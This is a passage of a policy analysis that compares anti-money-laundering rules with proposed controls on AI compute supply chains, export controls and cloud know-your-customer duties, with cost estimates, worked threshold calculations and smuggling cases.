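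The global cost totals cited in nearly every argument about these rules come mostly from companies that sell compliance software. ECAEF's *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing* gives a total of $274 billion for 2022, a figure that originated with LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which surveys compliance managers and scales up their answers. The company's total for 2023 was $206 billion. Costs are unlikely to have fallen by a quarter in a year, so the change probably reflects the method. A vendor also has a reason to make compliance look expensive, because it wants to sell banks something cheaper. Managers' estimates may also include fraud prevention or identity checks that the bank would do anyway.

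American banks had about $460 billion in operating expenses in 2018. If all of them had spent the highest share that GAO found, 2.4%, the total would have been about $11 billion. LexisNexis put the cost to American financial firms that year at about $25 billion, although it counted insurers and investment firms too.

But GAO's figure may be too low for the largest banks. No bank in its sample spent more than $21 million, so the sample can't have included a bank like J.P. Morgan, which has thousands of compliance staff. GAO also counted only direct costs to banks. When FinCEN introduced ownership reports for companies in 2022, it estimated that they would cost businesses about $22.7 billion in the first year and $5.6 billion a year after that. Most of that cost would have fallen on small firms with no involvement in money laundering.

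The rules also affect trade and payments. Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's foreign trade fell by 3.7% in the four years after an evaluation, and by less if its rules became more like those of its trading partners. Foreign direct investment, in which a company buys or builds a business abroad, rose by 8.1%, perhaps because investors trusted the country more. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs 2025), a Federal Reserve study, found that laundering risk raised the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement, plausibly because banks charge more for risk when they expect to be punished for taking it.

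### The dispute, and a study that could settle it

Critics argue that the costs far exceed the results. The rules have spread to almost every country over more than thirty years, yet governments still recover perhaps one dollar in several hundred of criminal money. Launderers move to a weaker bank or another kind of business, while honest borrowers in Colombia and small American banks bear the burden. Critics also say that if the system greatly reduced crime, someone should have been able to measure the effect by now.

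Defenders answer that seizure figures don't capture deterrence. Some evidence suggests that launderers do care about bank checks. Colombian drug money left the banks, and prosecutors said that Da Ying Sze's network preferred TD Bank because its policies were the most permissive. Defenders also point out that investigators use banks' reports to pursue other crimes. In GAO's survey of federal law enforcement, 72% had used the reports from 2015 to 2018 to find new subjects or expand investigations, according to regreport.info's *Report outlines key tools law enforcement using to follow, prosecute money laundering* (2020). A survey of users can't show how many of those cases would have failed without the reports.

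People disagree mostly about how much crime the rules prevent, and the reduction needed to justify the rules depends heavily on what compliance costs. Suppose criminals make $3 trillion a year and each dollar they make does a dollar of harm. If compliance costs $300 billion, the rules have to reduce crime by 10% to pay for themselves. If it costs $50 billion, a reduction of less than 2% is enough. Critics who accept the vendors' totals are therefore requiring a much larger reduction in crime than the official figures might support.

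The value of the reports would be fairly easy to test. Many local police agencies in the United States have no direct access to FinCEN's database. FinCEN could grant them access in random order, and researchers could compare how many serious cases the agencies solved with and without it.

To measure deterrence, researchers could repeat Fracassi and colleagues' comparison using FATF's current round of evaluations and better crime data. Each country would survey a random sample of residents every year about whether anyone had defrauded them and how much they had lost. Unlike police records, the survey figures wouldn't rise just because the police worked harder. Fraud suits the test because victims often send the money first to an account in their own country, where stricter bank checks should make a difference. Undercover officers would also record what launderers charged.

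If the defenders are right, launderers' fees should rise and fraud losses should fall in evaluated countries before they do in countries still awaiting evaluation, even if seizures stay close to zero. If the critics are right, only prosecutions and compliance budgets should grow. Such a study could probably detect a 10% fall in fraud but might well miss a 2% fall, so settling the argument would also require a reliable cost figure.

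## Where AI compute can be controlled, compared with banking

A launderer whom one American bank turns away can try more than 4,000 others. A developer that needs tens of thousands of advanced AI chips has far fewer suppliers, which is why people who want an AI agreement enforced through private firms often describe those suppliers as chokepoints. A step in a supply chain is a chokepoint to the extent that

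- the activity has to pass through it,
- few firms hold it,
- substitutes are slow or costly to develop.

Banks do only moderately well on the first test. Most large sums have to pass through a bank sooner or later, but drug traffickers also use cash, real estate and front companies. Banks do badly on the other two tests, because there are thousands of them and a customer can often switch in a week. Governments have made up for this by putting similar duties on almost everyone who handles money. About 335,000 firms and other filers report to FinCEN, and FATF's network covers some 200 countries, since a gap anywhere gives launderers a way through.

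If compute is a better chokepoint than banking, an AI agreement could work with far fewer firms and countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating compute: large training runs need buildings and a lot of power, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and computing operations can be counted. But a government that wants private firms to enforce the agreement also has to know how many firms there are at each step in supplying compute, and whether developers can bypass them.

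### From the lithography machine to the cloud

The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines (Fortune, 2024). Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most AI companies that design chips pay factories called foundries to make them. Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include chips for phones and cars, so TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher.

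AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data quickly to the processor beside it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. Samsung had 15% a year earlier, so buyers can switch among the three quite fast, though they would struggle to find a fourth supplier.

Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than half of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon design much of the rest, mostly for their own data centers. A rich company can therefore design its own chips instead of buying Nvidia's, but doing so takes years, and the company will probably still depend on TSMC to make them.

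After that, the supply chain includes many more companies. A dozen or so large companies, including Foxconn and Dell, assemble AI servers, and none has much that the others don't. The market researcher Synergy counted 1,136 very large data centers at the end of 2024. Some operators only lease out space and power and don't handle their tenants' chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60% of the cloud market in 2025, but dozens of smaller companies also rent out AI chips.

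| Step | Does the activity have to pass through it? | How many firms? | How hard are they to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Mostly | More than 4,000 in the US | Easy |
| EUV machines | Yes, for the most advanced chips | One | Very hard, perhaps a decade |
| Chip fabrication | Yes | One dominant, a few others | Hard, many years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes, for nearly all leading AI chips | Three | Hard, years |
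| Chip design | Yes | One dominant, several others | Hard, but some have done it |
| Servers and data centers | Yes | Dozens to hundreds | Fairly easy |
| Clouds | Only if the developer rents | Three large, dozens of small ones | Easy for small jobs, harder for the largest |

Compute is a much stronger chokepoint than banking at the top of the supply chain, but only somewhat stronger at the bottom. The firms at the top also know the least about how the chips are used. ASML knows which factories have its machines, but it can't tell whether a chip ends up in a hospital or in a forbidden training run. A cloud company is much closer to the customer. So an agreement could use chipmakers to limit how many chips a country or company holds, but it would need cloud companies and data centers to limit what developers do with them.

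Another difficulty is that Taiwan might not be able to sign a treaty that depended heavily on TSMC, which is based there, because China claims Taiwan and most countries don't recognize it as a state. FATF's informality has helped Taiwan take part in its regional body for Asia and the Pacific, under the name Chinese Taipei.

### Few firms are easy to supervise and hard to punish

An AI agency that stationed 20 examiners at each of 30 companies would need 600 people. Doing the same at every American bank would take more than 80,000. Coordination should also be easier. Gadinis and Mangels found that bankers accepted anti-laundering duties, probably in part because their rivals had to accept them too. Three memory makers can agree to accept such duties together much faster than 4,000 banks can, if competition law allows them to discuss it.

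The duties need not affect many customers either. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) would apply them only to providers that can support large-scale AI and to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They therefore expect little effect on competition, although regulators in the US and Britain were already investigating ties between cloud companies and AI developers.

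But with few firms, there are also fewer chances for one to catch what another missed. A launderer's money often passes through several banks. If three banks each have an independent 20% chance of noticing something wrong, the chance that at least one notices is 49%. A training run on a single cloud has only one observer, which would need a 49% chance of noticing to do equally well.

Large firms are also hard to threaten. American officials could destroy ABLV, a Latvian bank, with almost no harm to the United States, but they were unwilling to close HSBC or TD. Nobody could shut down TSMC as a punishment without disrupting the supply of chips for phones, cars and medical equipment. Cloud companies run government systems, and governments want them to build data centers in their own countries. Companies in this position can bargain over the rules before they pass and over the penalties afterwards.

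Regulators might do better with a version of TD's asset cap, such as a ban on adding AI chips until the company has fixed its checks. The penalty would hurt more in a fast-growing industry. If a cloud company's rivals are expanding by 50% a year, a one-year freeze would leave it a third smaller than if it had kept pace. The ban would also limit how much compute the company was failing to monitor.

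### When the cloud company owns part of its customer

A cloud company may lose a great deal by reporting an AI developer, because the two often have close ties, whereas a bank's shareholders rarely lose much when it reports a launderer. Heim and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest compute providers or in partnership with them, citing OpenAI's links with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Google trains its own models in its own data centers, so it would be checking itself.

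Suppose a cloud company notices that a run is about to pass the cap. Stopping it would lose the company $100 million in rent and reduce the developer's value by $10 billion. If the company lets the run continue, it has a 50% chance of being caught. Under the deterrence formula used for banks, the fine must be at least twice what the company would lose by stopping the run.

| Cloud company's share of the developer | Its loss if it stops the run | Fine needed to deter it from looking away |
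|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1 billion | More than $0.2 billion |
| 27% | $2.8 billion | More than $5.6 billion |
| All of it | $10 billion | More than $20 billion |

A penalty the size of TD's $3.09 billion would be enough only where the cloud company had no stake.

American banking law avoids much of this problem by separating banks from commerce. A company that owns a bank generally may not hold more than 5% of the voting shares of an ordinary business, though there are exceptions. Governments could in theory impose a similar separation on cloud companies and AI developers, but that would mean breaking up some of the world's most valuable companies. It seems more realistic to allow the ties but not take the companies' reports on trust. An outside examiner could compare a company's account of its own runs with the chipmaker's sales records and the power company's meter readings.

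Heim and colleagues argue that a developer should not escape the rules by calling its use of compute internal. That would close a loophole, but a company that supplies its own compute would still have no independent observer, so calling it an "intermediary" is misleading.

### Chips that developers own

A developer that buys its own chips and runs them in its own building is like someone who keeps cash at home: the bank knows about the withdrawal but doesn't see how the money is spent. The chip seller knows about the purchase, and in Google's case TSMC knows how many chips it made for the company, but no outside firm has to be involved when training starts. Ansari lists this as a main gap in monitoring through cloud companies' records.

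*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes an international registry that would fill part of the gap. Anyone with a large cluster of chips in a member state would have to report its location and capacity, any change of ownership, and who used it and for what. The registry would cover compute that developers own themselves, which a duty on cloud providers would not. But it relies on owners to declare their clusters, and a developer planning a forbidden run has a strong incentive to leave one out.

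Inspectors could look for undeclared clusters from the outside, which would help them choose which buildings to visit. Ansari describes two methods, measuring electricity use and photographing buildings in infrared to find waste heat. Neither method alone can distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

Chips sold before the agreement are even harder to control. FATF's standards require banks to check existing customers as well as new ones, which a bank can do because those customers still have accounts. A chipmaker may have no further dealings with a buyer, and the chips may have changed hands more than once since the sale.

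If the world's stock of compute doubled every year, chips sold before the agreement would make up only an eighth of it after three years. But if the agreement slowed chip production, those older chips would remain important for longer. Ansari cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters built into new chips, and then another four years to get them into wide enough use. These delays are a reason to count existing chips early, while sellers' records are still fresh.

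### Training runs with no obvious operator

Developers can also split a run among many sites. The 2023 US executive order on AI, revoked in January 2025, would have made cloud companies report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Suppose a developer uses ten clusters, each capable of 9 × 10¹⁹. Running at 40% of top speed, one cluster would take about 32 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. All ten together would take about three days if the links between them did not slow the work, and none would be large enough to report.

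Splitting a training run across ten clusters hides it from data center operators much better than from chip sellers, because someone would still have to buy the several hundred thousand chips the clusters contain. It is harder to decide whom to hold responsible if ten companies in ten countries each own a tenth of those chips.

FATF has already faced a similar problem in decentralized finance (DeFi), in which people trade and lend through programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, instead of through a bank. There may be no firm that holds the money or approves the transactions. By May 2026, users had about $87 billion deposited in these programs.

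FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) puts the duties on anyone who has "control or sufficient influence" over a service, not on the software itself. Supervisors should look for the people who can change or pause the program, set its fees, collect its profits or run the website through which most customers reach it. Voting rights also matter, because a few founders may hold most of the votes in a service that lets its users vote on every change.

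If the supervisor can name the people who control the service, they have to register and check their customers like any other financial firm. If somebody is clearly in control but hides behind a pseudonym, the same duties apply, though the supervisor may have to treat the service as unregulated in practice. If nobody is in control, FATF's standards don't apply, and governments have to rely on firms connected to the service, such as exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

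A company called bZeroX tried to take advantage of this. It handed its trading software to a group of token holders, Ooki DAO, and its founders advertised the move as a way to avoid regulation. The founders kept enough tokens to stay influential. In 2023 a US court held that the group could be liable like a person and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. The ruling has little weight as a precedent, because nobody appeared to defend the case.

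FATF has offered the control test since 2021, and the results so far are poor. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's 2026 survey, 132 had not identified any DeFi service that their rules should cover, and only two had licensed or registered any. This is even though the market is fairly concentrated, with the 12 largest programs holding more than 60% of the money. A sound definition of control evidently does little good if supervisors lack the skill or motive to apply it.

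The same test would apply to a scattered training run. An investigator would ask who chose the model's design, who pays for the chips, who can stop the run and who will receive the finished model. The answers should be easier to find than in DeFi, because a large training run stops if nobody pays for electricity, whereas a blockchain program can keep running after its creators abandon it. Leaderless training at the scale of a 10²⁶ cap therefore seems unlikely for now. A developer hiding behind shell companies is much more plausible, which is the familiar problem of finding a beneficial owner.

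Open-weight models are closer to the DeFi programs that nobody controls. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone can download them. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and some useful models run on a single server or a good laptop, so chip sellers and cloud companies are not a chokepoint for running them. Websites that host the weights could remove them, but copies would survive elsewhere, much as file sharing continued after Grokster lost in court. An agreement meant to control such models would have to apply before publication, while the developer still needs a large cluster for training.

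### China's separate supply chain

American export controls have given China a strong reason to build the whole chain itself, but its progress is uneven. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in some kinds of equipment, but that China's lithography output is stuck at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. Those five use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older technology. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported that in July China had only just begun producing its own advanced DUV machines.

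EUV is much further off. The startup Langdao Silex has shown a prototype light source and promises a commercial one in three to five years. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a workable EUV machine within a decade. One said that China announced a simpler lithography machine some years ago, but he has not heard of a factory using it for mass production.

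China's SMIC can still make fairly advanced chips without EUV by printing each layer several times with DUV machines, though this costs more and produces more defective chips. It has had plenty of foreign machines for this. By Tom's Hardware's count, a third of the machines ASML sold in 2025 went to China, though they were for older generations of chips. In memory, China's CXMT had 9% of world revenue from DRAM, which includes high-bandwidth memory, in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). The Korean firms are expected to keep their lead in high-bandwidth memory.

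China relies mainly on the technology company Huawei for domestic AI chips. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

A chip shortage matters a lot in a race to develop AI, but it does less to keep developers under a cap on total computing operations. Suppose the largest Chinese data center had 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. A run that took the American site a week would take the Chinese site about 100 days. A developer there could still exceed the cap, without any involvement from ASML, Nvidia or Microsoft.

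Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers can enforce limits is getting shorter, and may end before the necessary chip technology is ready. The lithography evidence suggests there is more time at the very top of the supply chain. But each use of the chokepoint against China gives Chinese firms and their government another reason to stop depending on it.

China's separate supply chain would be less of a problem if China joined an agreement, because that chain is also concentrated, mainly in SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and a few large cloud companies. Beijing could impose duties on them as easily as Washington could on Nvidia. Other governments would have to decide whether to believe those firms' reports, and China would have the same doubt about reports from Microsoft and Google. If China stayed out, the agreement could slow Chinese developers by restricting the machines and chips they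 still buy abroad, but no obliged entities inside China would report how developers used those made domestically.

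## Due diligence already required of chip sellers and clouds

American export controls have covered advanced AI chips since October 2022, and they already require sellers to check some of their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. They serve US policy toward rival countries rather than an agreement to limit AI, but they show how much of the banking model a government has managed to apply to chips so far.

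### Licenses, knowledge and red flags

A seller needs a license from BIS to send an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, to China, and BIS may refuse. The government makes that decision itself, but it deputizes the seller when the need for a license depends on facts about the customer that BIS can't see.

Suppose a company in Johor, Malaysia, ordered 2,000 H100s from a server maker in early 2026. Exports to Malaysia did not need a license then, but the seller would have needed one if it had "knowledge" that the chips were going on to China. The legal definition of knowledge, in force since 1996, is broader than the everyday one. It includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, as quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog. Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded facts it had.

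In *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells firms to look for red flags, which are warning signs that oblige a firm to inquire further before it goes ahead. One example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Another is a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance.

The seller may take the customer's word unless it sees a red flag. Then it has to ask questions, and if the answers don't satisfy it, it should drop the sale or send the facts to BIS and wait. It isn't allowed to protect itself by staying ignorant, for instance by telling its salespeople not to discuss where the chips are going. If the Johor company gave a law office as its address, the server maker would have to ask where the chips would run. A lease and a power contract for a real data center might satisfy the server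 maker.

In September 2025 BIS added a duty that resembles a bank's search for beneficial owners. A seller who knows that a blacklisted company owns part of a customer has to find out how large the stake is, or get a license if one is required. Two months later BIS suspended the duty until November 9, 2026.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Steps for Using the EAR* (2019) lists record-keeping as a step, and exporters generally have to keep their records for five years. BIS also sends officers abroad for end-use checks, visiting buyers to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. These visits need the cooperation of the host government, which China has often been slow to give.

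### What banks must do and chip sellers need not

| Duty | US bank | US chip seller |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Always | As far as a license, a red flag or a special rule requires |
| Report suspicions | Always | No general duty |
| Run a compliance program | Always | Recommended, and sometimes a condition of a license |
| Undergo routine examination | Yes | No, BIS investigates particular cases and shipments |
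| Have its government reviewed by other governments | Yes, through FATF | No |

The most important gap is probably that sellers have no duty to report suspicious customers. Export law makes the seller what Kraakman calls a "bouncer," who turns customers away, without also making it a "whistleblower." A server maker that distrusts the Johor company can refuse to sell to it without telling anyone, and the company can then try another server maker.

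The company's American bank, if it has one, has a stricter duty, even though the server maker knows far more about chips. A bank that suspects a payment is for smuggled chips has to file a suspicious-activity report. Since 2023, FinCEN and BIS have asked banks to mark such reports with a special code.

Because no rule requires chip sellers to have a compliance program, BIS generally has to wait for a violation before it can penalize them. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can penalize a bank for weak checks before anyone proves that a launderer got through. BIS also has no examiners who regularly review Nvidia's customer files.

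No organization like FATF inspects how well governments enforce controls on chips. Forty-two states coordinate their export lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but they don't evaluate one another, and *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) called the arrangement largely dysfunctional.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

Until November 2026, Chinese companies legally barred from buying H100s could usually rent them. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

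The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed identity checks for cloud customers. The proposal followed from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia got into government networks partly through cloud services. President Biden's 2023 order on AI extended the effort to cover the training of large models.

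Under the proposal, American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses. If a foreign customer planned to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the cloud company would have had to report the expected computing power, the start and end dates and the customer's security practices. Commerce could then have ordered the company to close the account. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* noted that the duty to report would arise from "knowledge", defined about as broadly as in the export rules.

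This proposed rule was the closest any US government has come to copying bank regulation for compute, but it has stalled. Officials meant to finish it by the end of 2024. It then lost one of its two legal foundations when Trump revoked Biden's order. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. A year later, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still found no binding obligation on cloud companies to verify their customers. The proposal still appears to be stalled in early December 2026.

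Some critics doubted that the checks would work. IST, a security think tank, warned that because they applied only to foreigners, bad actors would use American front men or invent American identities. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, pointed in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had used valid accounts to stay hidden in American networks. ITIF feared that the paperwork would take staff away from catching such groups.

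These are good objections to the cybersecurity half of the proposal, since a hacker may need only one cheap server, but they are weaker for AI training. An American front man who wants to rent 10,000 advanced chips has to explain where he got the money, and the cloud company has few enough customers of that size that it can ask each of them.

### The presumption placed on foundries in 2025

In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied doing business with Huawei. Under the ordinary red-flag guidance, TSMC could rely on what its customer said unless something looked wrong.

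The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued in January 2025, reversed that burden. A foundry now has to presume that an advanced logic chip is an AI chip for data centers, which it can't send to China without a license. It can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if a trusted company that makes or packages the chip confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That threshold easily separates Apple's A17 Pro phone chip, which has 19 billion, from an H100, which has 80 billion. Foundries also have to send BIS information about certain designers it has not yet approved, which is about the closest export law comes to routine reporting on customers.

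The presumption relies on the number of transistors, which TSMC can estimate from the chip's size and the process used to make it, even though it cannot know what Sophgo intends. A smuggler can lie about the customer much more easily than about the chip's physical features. In November 2026, BIS removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers based in, or owned from, certain countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

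### Red flags for data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on May 13, 2025, added 11 red flags for AI chips. A seller should be wary if the buyer

- never received advanced chips before October 2022,
- gives a home address for more chips than one person could use,
- won't say where its parent company has its headquarters,
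- can't confirm that its data center has enough power, cooling and space,
- rents out computing power but can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

BIS also recommends that sellers get a signed statement from the data center and then visit it or send an independent auditor. It advises extra scrutiny of sites that can supply advanced servers with more than 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts can run roughly 7,000 H100s, since each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

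The guidance is not binding, but a seller who ignores a published red flag makes it easier for prosecutors to show knowledge. The main weakness of the guidance is that several flags depend on what the customer says about itself. The flag for new buyers also fits nearly every honest AI company founded since 2022.

In January 2026 BIS even relied on buyers inside China to screen who uses the chips. It agreed to consider individual applications to sell Chinese customers chips such as Nvidia's H200. One condition published in the Federal Register is that the buyer run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks so that barred parties can't use the chips remotely, but American examiners can't enter data centers in China to verify that it does.

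### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Ten months later, BIS closed much of the rental loophole with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, without prior public comment. The Treasury, which also oversees FinCEN, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

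An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company headquartered elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. Chip exporters, data centers and foreign foundries have to check their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media.

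Computing power counts as significant when its total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16 = 15,824, and it takes at least 759 H100s to exceed the threshold.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
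|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

These figures are consistent with the January rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) named the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips below 21,000 TPP. The number of chips a customer can rent will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

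The threshold is low compared with what large-scale AI training requires. Running at 40% of top speed, 759 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, which a developer would have to spread over at least 43 data centers to stay under the threshold.

BIS anticipated that trick by also applying the threshold to linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, so the 43 sites would probably count as linked. But the rule depends on what each firm knows. If 43 different companies owned the sites, each might see only a customer that rented 750 chips and sent a lot of data elsewhere.

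The rule also covers chips that left the factory long ago. Suppose the Johor company rents 500 H100s to a game developer headquartered in Shenzhen, and later rents it 300 more. The total is now 12.7 million TPP, so the Johor company needs a license even though no chip has moved. It would need one even if it had bought the chips secondhand. The duty falls on whoever currently holds the chips, which partly solves the problem of chips their makers have lost track of.

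Data centers that were already providing that much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would limit a growing data center much as the asset cap limits TD Bank.

BIS added a license requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them or tighten their licenses. This resembles FATF's grey list, except that the United States alone writes the standard, judges other countries and imposes the penalty. A country such as Malaysia can't vote on the rule or evaluate the United States in return.

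There still seems to be a large gap for chips rented out from inside the United States. Export rules cover goods that leave the country or change hands abroad. If an American cloud company installs chips in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese firm, nothing has been exported in the usual sense. The 2024 proposal would have required the company to identify that customer, but the new rule apparently does not, since BIS describes it as applying to overseas data centers.

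### How many chips get through

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A month later, the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months.

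The range is so wide that it is hard to use for judging the rules, but even the middle figure would matter under an agreement. If all 140,000 chips were H100s in one building, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks at 40% of top speed. In practice, smugglers sell several models of chip in small lots to many buyers, and combining them into one cluster takes skill.

Rented access is even harder to count, because it was mostly legal. In the best-known case, which Reuters reported in 2024, Shenzhen University paid about $28,000 through an intermediary to use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips on Amazon's cloud. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, the case came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

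The November rule would not have stopped this case, though supporters of stricter rules often cite it, because the university was far too small a customer. At $4 an hour for each chip, a low price at the time, $28,000 bought 7,000 chip-hours, which 759 H100s would use up in less than ten hours. The case is better evidence that Amazon had no duty to find out who was behind the intermediary.

The suspicions about Megaspeed, which bought Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia, involve much larger sales. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly sent on to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the November rule, amid a scandal that partly concerned his ties to a Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves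 to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips, but a seller has little incentive to look hard for red flags in a customer that brings it $12 billion in deals.

### Prosecutions, penalties and the agency behind them

American prosecutors have brought several large chip-smuggling cases. In December 2025 they announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Others charged in the same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

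In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that this company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. If that is true, an end-use check that only counts machines can miss a diversion entirely, and inspectors would have to turn the servers on to detect dummies.

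The biggest recent corporate penalties were for exports of chip design software and chipmaking equipment, rather than chips. Cadence, which makes the software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million for sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for shipping equipment to SMIC through South Korea. Both companies were penalized for their own exports, and no chipmaker or cloud company appears to have received a penalty like TD Bank's for failing to notice what its customers were doing. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might owe $1 billion or more over the Huawei chips, but no such penalty seems to have followed.

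Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* reported in 2025 that a senior BIS official wanted more significant penalties, but the law caps civil penalties for large sales at twice the value of the transaction. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. A seller with that margin gains $75 million from a forbidden $100 million sale and risks a $200 million fine, so the fine alone deters it only if the chance of being caught is above 37.5%. Criminal charges and the loss of export rights would lower that threshold. The 2024 smuggling estimates suggest that the real chance of detection for any one shipment is well below 37.5%.

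BIS is small for what it has to do. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million, to cover all export controls, not just chips. TD Bank spent more than twice as much that year on fixing its own money-laundering checks. BIS has only several hundred employees, and in 2024 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer could have visited only a small fraction of the data centers in Johor and Singapore, let alone turned on the servers.

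### Cost, unclear tests and lost sales

Companies complained about the cost of the 2024 cloud proposal before anyone had measured it. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the duties potentially burdensome and compared them with those in finance. They also noted that the proposal's "expansive" definition of cloud services would include companies that only speed up websites or look up internet addresses.

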